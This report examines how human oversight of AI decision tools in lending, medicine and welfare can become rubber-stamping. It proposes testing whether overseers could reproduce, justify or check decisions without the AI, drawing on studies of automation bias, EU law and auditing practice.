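# Independent reconstructability as a test of whether human oversight of AI is real

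## What human oversight of AI is for and how it becomes a formality

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making a person, the overseer, responsible for approving, changing or stopping what an AI system decides or recommends. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such systems to score loan applicants, read scans, sort CVs and assess benefit claims, and lawmakers in many countries permit this on condition that a human stays involved. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes why this condition appeals to governments. Agencies hope for accuracy and consistency from algorithms but worry about errors, biases and failure to account for individual circumstances, and a human reviewer seems to offer the benefits without the dangers.

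Having a human reviewer does not guarantee that the review changes anything. An overseer who reads each case and catches mistakes can leave records that look identical to those of one who just clicks through a queue. One possible way to tell them apart is to ask whether the overseer could reproduce or justify the decision from the evidence, without the AI's output. This report calls that ability "independent reconstructability", which is a descriptive label rather than an established term. Writers who rely on the idea mostly put it in their own words.

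### What an overseer does

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It consists of monitoring and intervening, and they measure its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. In one of their examples, a tool examines head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan and decides what to do. A senior radiologist may audit those decisions, and a safety officer may watch for a decline in the tool's performance over time.

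These people stand in different causal positions, which Baum and Laux (2026) call a gate and a switch in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is a gate if nothing happens until they approve, and a switch if the system acts by default and they can step in. The two designs may look similar on screen. One carries out the computer's suggestion once the human approves it, and the other carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a fixed time. But when the human is away, the first design halts and the second carries out every suggestion.

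Someone who reviews results in aggregate, by reading daily logs or running a weekly audit, can adjust or retrain the system to correct future decisions, but not those already made. A single product can combine all of these kinds of oversight. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change and can override the route the car has chosen, but has no time to intervene in emergency braking and can only set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

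Baum and Laux reserve the phrase "human oversight" for a person who monitors a process from outside it and has the preparation to intervene. On their account, an employee who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is not an overseer, even if no case can proceed without that click. Green uses the phrase more broadly, for any human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a decision, including a judge's choice whether to follow a risk score.

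### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Suppose an office manager approves travel expenses with the help of software that marks each claim green or red. In the first week, the manager opens every receipt. The software is right nearly every time, and by the third month the manager just follows the colour without opening the receipts. The manager approves a duplicate hotel bill because the software did not flag it, and rejects a valid claim marked red, although the receipt on file would have shown that it was valid.

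Both mistakes are examples of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice over other evidence or to miss what it does not flag. Missing the duplicate bill is an omission error, and rejecting the valid claim is a commission error. A manager need not be lazy to make either one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system performs reliably, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness", so improving a system can make its overseer less attentive.

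Rubber-stamping, or approval without judgement, can result from automation bias or from the way an organisation is run. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in EU institutions, describes several cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019, software compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but heavy workloads and poor training made that difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it for fear of scrutiny from above.

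Expertise gives only partial protection. The EDPS also cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI's suggested classification beside it. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations, and it recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on such recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

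### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 policy documents that mandate or advise human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three are proposed or enacted laws, eight are official guidance, and ten concern two contested American uses of algorithms: risk scores in criminal justice and a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green then compared what each document required of the human with research on whether humans can do it.

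Twenty of the documents, all legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. Green objects that an agency can easily avoid such a rule. In criminal justice and child welfare, a human typically makes the final decision already, so the restriction doesn't cover many of the systems that cause public outcry. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. Many of these laws also give people a right to human intervention after a decision, but this puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know the right exists.

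Another fourteen documents emphasise that the human must be free to depart from the algorithm. But people misjudge when to depart from it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the tool would have released. Several studies also found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

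The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found no precise definition in any of them and no standard for deciding whether an arrangement qualifies, but did find some common expectations. The reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Research gives little support to any of these as a remedy. Judges already have the authority to disagree, with the results just described. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust that output more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify.

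Green concludes that oversight policies can do harm, because they reassure the public about weak systems and shift the blame for failures from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff. Green proposes instead that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

Green's count of policies is solid, but his conclusion about human ability is less certain. Some of the studies behind it tested people on simulated decisions, and Green reports one field evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also treats the upper limit of human oversight as an open empirical question, and considers it promising to have people make a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Sterz and colleagues read the literature as mixed. More recent evidence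 tends to support Green but doesn't settle the question. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. The combination brought gains where the AI was not the better of the two, which suggests that much depends on how well the human performs unaided. This matters for oversight because agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

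### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight of AI reduces risk if and only if that person meets four conditions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this might come from a stop button, though a broken one would give only the appearance of power. For a tool that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking and report the problem may be enough. Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Self-control means that the overseer can choose what to do and carry it through, which exhaustion or a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on may prevent. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks in question. A racist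 who supervises an admissions system could have the other three and use them to push applicants of colour down the ranking.

On a common philosophical view, the first three are also the conditions for holding someone morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This strengthens Green's complaint about blame, because an agency that gives its overseer no time to learn about a case also removes the basis for holding them responsible for the outcome.

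The conditions help to separate failures that look alike. Many of the Polish advisers lacked causal power in practice, whatever their job description said. The EDPS reads Robodebt as a failure of intentions, since staff could in theory have overridden the notices but worked towards their targets. The office manager with the expense claims has the authority and presumably the goodwill, but has stopped looking and so lacks knowledge of the particular claim. Epistemic access can also be weakened in a less visible way. An overseer who sees the system's answer first tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so even a conscientious reading of the file may not be independent. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough.

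### What European law requires, and from when

Two European laws matter most here. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators have tried to close the loophole that Green describes. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office added that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely "rubberstamped". Both expect the reviewer to consider all the available information and to have the authority to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

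The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Article 14 obliges providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

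- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

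Baum and Laux see Article 14 of the AI Act as a real advance over the GDPR because it requires human oversight to be effective, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, is concerned with whether a human was present. Article 14's list matches power, knowledge and self-control well, but its treatment of automation bias is thin. Providers must help overseers stay aware of the bias, but the research in Green's survey found that awareness is not enough.

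None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. *Digital Omnibus on AI* records that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed their deadlines for the EU's harmonised technical standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, when the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) was last updated, the bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Even a finished standard would not settle what "effective" oversight means, because Sterz and colleagues expect the courts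 to have to decide that case by case.

An inspector who visits an agency in 2028 will probably find a stop button, training records and a named officer with authority to override. The office manager with the expense claims could show all of these too. The inspector might also count how often the officer disagrees with the system, but that count is hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, and some of the guidance Green reviewed treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the machine is deciding alone. Yet an officer who studied every file would also agree most of the time if the system were good, and frequent disagreement can make decisions worse, as it did with the American judges. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*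 (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. The laws don't specify which test to use, or how an outsider could tell whether an officer examined a case before agreeing with the system.

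## The criterion: reproducing, justifying or checking a decision

An inspector can find out whether an officer could have handled a case alone, even if the inspector cannot see whether the officer read the file. If the officer could neither reach the decision nor defend it without the AI, the officer's approval probably added little to the system's output.

### The test in symbols

In this section, H is the overseer, E is the evidence about the case, A is the AI's output and D is the final decision. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, H is the loan officer, E is the application with its payslips and bank statements, A is the AI's recommendation to refuse, and D is the refusal the bank sends. H often signs off on A unchanged, but A and D need separate letters because H may overrule the AI.

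D is independently reconstructable for H if H, working from E within set limits of time and tools, can reproduce or justify D without A. People often confuse these two abilities with the related ability of checking D.

| Ability | What H starts from | What H must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | E | Reach a decision H(E) that counts as the same as D, or H(E) ≈ D |
| Justification | E and D | Give reasons from E that support D more strongly than they support a rival decision D′ |
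| Checking | E and a proposed answer X | Accept X if it is right and reject X if it is wrong |

The second row includes a rival because a plausible reason for a decision may not favour it over the alternative. For example, "the applicant has debts" does not favour refusal over approval if most successful applicants also have debts.

Checking in this sense requires more than the word means in some professions. Pfeiffer (2020), writing about medication safety, defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. Pfeiffer treats deciding whether a dose calculation is correct as a different activity because it takes critical thinking. A clerk who confirms that the refusal letter matches the computer screen has made a check by this definition, but has learned nothing about whether the bank should have refused.

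### Which ability implies which

Most people cannot find the two prime factors of 8,051 in their heads. If they are told that the factors are 83 and 97, they can confirm this in about a minute by multiplying them. They can check the answer even though they could not have reproduced it. The multiplication also justifies the answer, since it supports this pair of primes and no other. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the extreme case of two 1,000-digit primes, where confirming the factors takes a split second but finding them is practically impossible.

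Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but verifying that it is healthy would take years.

Checking a bare answer is also as hard as deciding the case when only two answers are possible. A loan officer who can reliably tell whether "refuse" is right can decide the application, because the only alternative is "approve".

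A certificate, meaning material supplied with an answer that lets someone check it without trusting whoever produced it, can make checking a decision easier than reproducing it again. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a way through. If the AI only says "yes", the human has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws the path, the human can trace it. The certificate can only confirm the answer, since a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. It may also fail to rule out alternatives. If the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits and draws only the route to its choice, the human still doesn't know whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help.

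Being able to reproduce a decision does not always mean being able to check it. Someone who reliably works out the right answer can compare it with a proposed one, provided that only one answer is right. But reproducing D means matching it, and D may be wrong. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written independently from the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, draws the lesson that independence is a relation between reviewer and system, so the same reviewer may be independent of one system and share the blind spots of another. An overseer who shares the AI's blind spots will reproduce its mistakes instead of catching them.

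A person may be able to reproduce a decision without being able to justify it, or to justify a decision they could not have reproduced. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is about to deteriorate but be unable to name the signs that showed it. A student may follow and defend a proof that they would never have found.

### The strict and the lenient reading

On the strict reading, "without the AI's output" means that the overseer does not see the output. On the lenient reading, the overseer may see it but does not assume it is correct.

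When hospital nurses double-check a drug dose, the second nurse may calculate it independently or review the first nurse's calculation. Suppose a doctor orders 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 18 kg, and the first nurse misplaces the decimal point and writes 27 mg. A second nurse who starts from the order and the child's weight gets 270 mg, and the disagreement exposes the error. A second nurse who has already seen "27 mg" may notice the error, or may follow the first nurse's working and repeat it.

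The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* uses the strict version, defining an independent second check as one in which two people verify the information separately, without knowing each other's results. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, says that a second practitioner who has to verify a dose must be able to complete the calculation independently. A literature review from NursingCenter (2019) contrasts independent double checks with "primed" ones, but only three of the studies it covers distinguished the two, so it is hard to learn from them how much independence contributes.

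Ghanem's conditions for human review of AI-written software are close to the strict reading. The reviewer must be able to do the task unaided, must stay in practice, and must record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Fok and Weld take something like the lenient view. In the arrangement they study, the human sees the AI's recommendation from the start, and an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps the human verify that recommendation.

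Much disagreement about the test comes from mixing these readings. The objection that it would rule out using any answer too hard for humans to find, such as the factors of a very large number, applies to the strict reading. The objection that anyone can talk themselves into an answer once they have seen it applies to the lenient one. A defender who answers the first objection by pointing to certificates and the second by hiding the output is defending a different test each time.

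The lenient reading is reasonable where a check settles the matter, as multiplication does. Where someone has to weigh the evidence, the strict reading is safer, because overseers who have seen A cannot easily tell how much of their opinion came from it.

The choice also affects what justification can mean. If D is just A with a signature, showing H the decision reveals the AI's output. On the strict reading, H therefore has to decide first and give reasons, and the examiner then compares H's decision with D. This means H has to reproduce D in order to justify it. Only on the lenient reading can H justify a decision that H would not have reached.

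Even a perfect checker needs some ability to decide cases unaided. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, and when it is wrong they sort the image themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Both check the AI equally well, but Avery is better at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

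### What an examiner must fix beforehand

The claim that "the overseer can reproduce the decision" is too vague to test until the examiner settles several details, starting with who the overseer is. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, separates first-degree overseers, who help to shape a decision, from second-degree overseers, who review it afterwards. A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool needs to know medicine, whereas someone who audits the tool for bias may need statistics. The auditor would be bad at reproducing diagnoses, but that doesn't undermine the audit, because the decision to test is the auditor's verdict on the tool. A reviewer who hears individual appeals is also a second-degree overseer, but does need to be able to decide the cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations may appoint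 either subject experts or people trained to detect AI failures; the test suits the subject experts better.

Time and tools matter just as much. Someone with a calculator and a list of primes can try them in order and find on the 23rd attempt that 83 divides 8,051, and someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can factor it without a calculator. "Cannot factor 8,051" was true only of a person with no tools and little patience. A fair test gives the overseer the time and tools available on an ordinary working day. Ghanem concludes that approving each action individually is not an option when the time available for a decision is shorter than a competent reviewer needs. The permitted tools should not include a second AI trained on the same data as the first, since it may repeat the same errors even if another company built it.

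The examiner also has to decide what belongs in E. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a checker who reads only a scientific paper cannot tell whether a cited work exists, because the reference looks the same either way. They mention a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, which came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. If E is the report alone, even an excellent reviewer will miss the invented quotation, so E has to include access to the sources.

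E should also exclude traces of A, such as passages the AI highlighted, a summary it wrote, or a queue it sorted by risk. Green notes that people unknowingly give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises.

The test also needs a standard for how closely a reproduced decision must match the original. A drug dose may have to match almost exactly, while a hospital might accept any triage decision in the same urgency band. If the band is wide enough, every reviewer will pass, and the test won't show whether oversight is real.

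The result also depends on which cases the examiner picks. An overseer may reproduce routine decisions but fail on the unusual ones for which the organisation wanted a human. Ghanem recommends separate results for each type of fault, because a reviewer might be independent of a code generator on memory errors but share its blind spots on access rules.

### Luck, discretion and reasons for anything

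A reviewer who chooses between approval and refusal by tossing a coin will match the final decision, D, about half the time. At a bank that approves nine applications in ten, a reviewer who approves everything will match it nine times in ten. Reproducing D in a single case is therefore weak evidence of ability. The examiner needs either a success rate over many cases, compared with what these reviewers would achieve, or reasons that favour D over the alternatives.

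Luck can also affect the outcome of a decision. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical applications, so no one could have predicted from the applications that one would repay the loan and the other would default. They argue that reliance on an AI should be judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the human, not by how individual cases turn out. It makes sense to judge overseers similarly, by whether the evidence supported their decision when they made it.

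Some decisions have no single right answer. Suppose one judge imposes 16 months after consulting a risk score, another judge with the same file but no score would have imposed 14, and lawyers regard both sentences as defensible. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, whose work Fok and Weld draw on, distinguish "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from "judgmental" tasks, which do not. Choosing between 14 and 16 months is judgmental, so an examiner who required judges to reproduce the sentence exactly would fail good judges.

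The solution is to set a range that counts as the same decision and to choose the rival D′ from outside it. The judge then has to show why the file supports 16 months over a fine or five years, but not why it supports 16 over 14. But if the risk score pushed every sentence up by two months, each might stay within its range, and only a comparison across many cases would reveal the shift.

An official who could justify approving or refusing the same benefit claim equally well fails the test, though the case may look similar to the judge's. As Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." The judge could at least rule out a fine and five years, but the official cannot rule out either decision, so a well-written letter of refusal is no evidence that the claim deserved refusal.

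Sometimes the evidence is balanced, and an official who says so has understood the file. A rule about who bears the burden of proof can then settle the claim. But an official who finds every file balanced is a concern. An examiner can look for this by asking the official to argue against D as well as for it.

### Having the ability and using it

A doctor studies a scan and correctly concludes that a shadow is harmless. The doctor then sees that the AI has classified the shadow as a tumour, defers to it, and records a tumour. The doctor was able to decide this case, but H(E) is "harmless" and D is "tumour", so the doctor's unaided judgement does not reproduce the recorded decision. This mismatch shows that D came from the AI.

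The expenses manager who stopped opening receipts is harder to detect. Given the receipts and an afternoon, the manager would reproduce nearly every decision and so pass the test without having reviewed any claims. Passing shows only that a real review was possible. The test measures knowledge and skill, which are only part of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

Evidence that reviewers use their ability to judge independently has to come from their daily work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making staff form their own judgement before they see the recommendation, requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Ghanem measures ability separately from use, by having an examiner plant faults and count how many the reviewer catches unaided. For use, the examiner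 checks how many decisions have a judgement recorded before the machine's verdict, and compares how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often it errs. In Ghanem's view, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it.

Under a judgement-first procedure, the overseer records a decision before seeing the AI's. With this procedure, the doctor could still have deferred to the AI, but the original diagnosis would have been on file, and a colleague could have asked why the doctor abandoned it.

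### Explanations, records, appeals and the power to override

Organisations often respond to doubts about oversight by explaining the model, keeping better records, opening a route of appeal or giving staff the power to override it. These measures are useful, but an organisation could adopt all of them and still employ an overseer who could not decide any case independently.

An explanation of the model shows the overseer how it produced A, which may have little bearing on whether A is right. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the model, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and an overseer who sees only that reason may reject a correct answer.

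Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. In five, by their assessment, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the human and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and the explanations may have contributed nothing to the gain in the remaining three. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results, so the pattern supports their theory but does not independently test it.

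Records serve another purpose. Kostakis Bouzoukas, in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, proposes that organisations regularly practise reconstructing one recent case from their files. Within a set time, for which 72 hours might be a starting point, a team assembles a packet containing:

- a timestamped trail of the input, the AI's output, any human edits and the action taken
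- the version of the system then in force, with its instructions and settings
- the main inputs that shaped the outcome and where they came from
- the person responsible, the checks made and the reasons for any later changes

Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. A comment on the European Commission's forum, under the post *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, uses "reconstructable oversight" for a similar property of records, a term easily confused with independent reconstructability. A proof drill reconstructs what happened, whether or not the overseer could have decided the case. A perfect packet might show that the overseer approved a refusal four seconds after it appeared, while a very able overseer would fail the drill if the office kept poor logs.

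*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a higher standard for records. A record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader, using only the record and the material it refers to, could explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Re-deriving a decision is close to reproducing it, but the reader need not be the overseer, and a record can also meet this requirement by stating why nobody can re-derive the decision. Brandes states that a sufficient record can document a wrong decision. Automatic checks cannot even establish that a record is true, and a false record passed every check Brandes devised.

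Contestability concerns whether the people affected by a decision can challenge it. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) describes several routes for doing so, including courts, mediation and an ombudsperson. An appeal can also expose errors that no overseer could have found in the file. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes decisions that misjudge what the evidence warrants from decisions that misjudge the person's actual situation. An overseer working from E can catch a bank's error in refusing an applicant whose file supports approval. If the file supports refusal but the applicant would in fact have repaid, the overseer has no evidence of the error until the applicant provides it, which an appeal allows them to do.

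H can have the power to change D without knowing when to use it. A benefits officer, for example, may have full authority to reverse any refusal but no idea which refusals are wrong. A person can also have the knowledge without the power. Laux notes that some aircraft makers have built flight systems that can overrule the pilot's input, while others let the pilot overrule the automation. A pilot in the first kind of aircraft may know exactly what to do but be unable to do it.

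## Why approval needs grounds of its own

When a bank or a public agency requires a person to approve each AI output, it usually hopes that this person will stop the wrong ones. If that is the purpose, there is a short argument that the overseer needs some ability to judge the case independently:

1. Approval guards against error only if the overseer approves wrong outputs less often than right ones.
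2. The overseer can do this only with information about correctness beyond the output itself.
3. Only an overseer who can reproduce, justify or check the decision has such information and can use it.

The first two premises are convincing once their scope is clear. The third is too strong, but a narrower version of it is defensible.

### Approving wrong outputs less often than right ones

Suppose an AI makes recommendations on 10,000 loan applications and gets 500 of them, or 5%, wrong. A reviewer who rejects every tenth recommendation without reading it will reject about 50 wrong ones and 950 right ones. Of the 9,000 that go through, 450 are wrong, which is still 5%. In general, if the reviewer approves a share w of the wrong recommendations and a share r of the right ones, the error rate among approved recommendations is

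0.05w / (0.05w + 0.95r)

This is below 5% only if w is smaller than r.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, describes the same point with two quantities. Sensitivity measures how well an overseer distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting something. If a manager tells reviewers to be more sceptical, only their criterion may change. They will then catch more errors but also reject more sound recommendations, without getting better at telling the two apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies both quantities to overseers that accept or reject recommendations, though its overseers are language models.

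One objection to the first premise is that approval has other purposes, such as making someone responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses "tracing" to mean that a system's behaviour leads back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Approval can also give someone the power to stop a system. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues that indicate risk, and a worker who couldn't plan a factory robot's movements can still see that a colleague has stepped into its path. An applicant may also want a person to hear their case even if that person is no more accurate than the machine.

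These are good reasons to keep a human involved, and the argument doesn't apply to the worker with the stop button. But none of them makes approved recommendations more accurate. The appeal to responsibility also partly supports the argument, because a person who cannot judge a decision has hardly "understood" it.

### Information beyond the output

A reviewer who sees only the word "refuse" cannot tell a wrong refusal from a right one. Even an obviously absurd output, such as a dose a thousand times too high, is recognisable only to a reviewer who knows what normal doses are.

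A track record can also help a clerk catch errors. Suppose the AI refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 applications and is wrong about 13% of those, but is wrong about only 3% of the 8,000 it approves. A clerk who knows these rates and holds back every refusal will stop 260 of the AI's 500 errors without being able to judge any of the applications. The clerk will also hold up 1,740 correct refusals and cannot tell them from the errors. Someone else has to decide those 2,000 cases, and someone must have worked out which past recommendations were wrong to compile the record.

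A system can also flag its low-confidence outputs. Sterz and colleagues found that confidence scores help people inconsistently. They also cite research showing that, for certain tasks, joint decisions are more accurate when the human must choose from a set of answers proposed by the system. Choosing from the set still takes some ability, but less than finding the answer among all the possibilities. Neither method helps much when the system makes an error with high confidence.

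The clerk is therefore a counterexample to the third premise as worded. A more defensible version is that someone must be able to reproduce, justify or check a decision in order to catch errors that no flag or track record identifies, and to settle cases that a flag sends for review. An organisation can divide this work between a clerk and a specialist, but it still needs the specialist.

Partial checks raise a similar difficulty. A loan officer who compares the stated income with the payslips will catch a wrong income figure, even if the officer could not assess the whole application. This check may be enough if wrong figures are the main risk, but it will not catch an AI that reads the income correctly and gives it too much weight.

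People may also overestimate what their partial checks cover. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, meaning faults with no obvious symptom. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never generated evidence that would have exposed the fault, and others had the evidence but misread it. This last group shows why the third premise requires the overseer to be able to use the information as well as have it.

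### Why the ability is not enough

Even in its narrower form, the argument makes the ability necessary for catching errors, but not sufficient. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that could still have been caught when two nurses double-checked the drug. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not recognise the error. Some may not have known the right answer, but others could probably have found it under calmer conditions.

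Seeing the machine's answer can also change how the evidence looks. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* asked participants to compare an unknown perpetrator's face with three possible matches. The study gave each match a random similarity score and attributed it to facial recognition software. Participants judged faces with higher scores to look more like the perpetrator. In this task, 74% identified one of the three as the perpetrator, although all three were presumably innocent. Some of them might have picked a face even without the scores.

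### How much an agreement is worth

The benefit of a second opinion depends on how much its errors overlap with the first opinion's. Suppose the AI is again wrong in 5% of 10,000 yes/no decisions, and an overseer working alone is wrong in 15%. The table shows three possibilities.

| | Errors are independent | Overseer errs on half of the AI's errors | Overseer copies the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,075 | 8,250 | 9,500 |
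| Both wrong | 75 | 250 | 500 |
| Only the overseer right | 425 | 250 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 1,425 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Share of agreed decisions that are wrong | 0.9% | 2.9% | 5% |

In the first column, the overseer is also wrong on 15% of the AI's 500 errors, or 75 cases. The two agree on 8,150 decisions, and those 75 errors make up about 0.9% of them. In the second column, the overseer has the same overall accuracy but shares 250 of the AI's errors, so 250 of the 8,500 agreed decisions, or 2.9%, are wrong. An overseer who copies the AI's answers adds nothing, however accurate they would be unaided.

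If q is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer also makes when working alone, the error rate among agreed decisions is 0.05q / (0.8 + 0.1q). Once q passes about 89%, this rate exceeds the AI's own 5%, so a recommendation the overseer agrees with is slightly less likely to be right than the AI's recommendations overall. The overseer then rejects a larger share of the AI's right answers than of its wrong ones, which is the failure that the first premise describes.

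The overseer in this example makes three times as many errors as the AI and is still useful, though that may change as systems improve. The overseer's value depends on how disagreements are resolved. With independent errors, the two disagree in 1,850 cases, and the AI is right in 77% of them. If the overseer always prevails, the final error rate is 15%, three times the AI's own rate. If the AI always prevails, the rate is 5% and the review has changed nothing. If a third party could settle every disagreement correctly, only the 75 shared errors would remain, or 0.75% of all decisions. If the overseer shared half of the AI's errors, the lowest possible error rate would be 2.5%.

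Agreement rates are misleading here because the less useful overseer has the higher one. The independent overseer agrees with the AI 81.5% of the time, while the copier agrees 100% of the time.

### Reperformance in auditing

Some professions had rules for obtaining an independent second result long before they used AI. Auditors call one version reperformance. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, defines it in *AS 1105* as independently carrying out procedures or controls that company staff originally performed. For example, if an employee matched invoices to delivery records, the auditor repeats the matching for some of those invoices.

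The standard treats evidence the auditor obtains directly as generally more reliable than indirect evidence. Asking staff whether a control works is not enough on its own. Watching them carry it out provides evidence only about that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. The standard also lists recalculation, which covers only mathematical accuracy. Recalculating an invoice total, for example, confirms the sum but not that the goods arrived.

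An auditor does not have to redo everything. The standard allows the auditor to test all items, selected items or a sample. But if the auditor picks items because they look suspicious or valuable, the results don't extend to the rest. A bank that had specialists redo the assessments of only its largest loans would learn little about its small ones.

The Center for Audit Quality (2019) highlights the rule that an auditor may not infer that a control works just because other tests found no misstatements in the accounts. Similarly, if nobody has found errors in the AI decisions that a human review desk approved, the desk may be catching errors, or the AI may have made none that anyone would notice. Testing the desk itself would show whether it catches errors.

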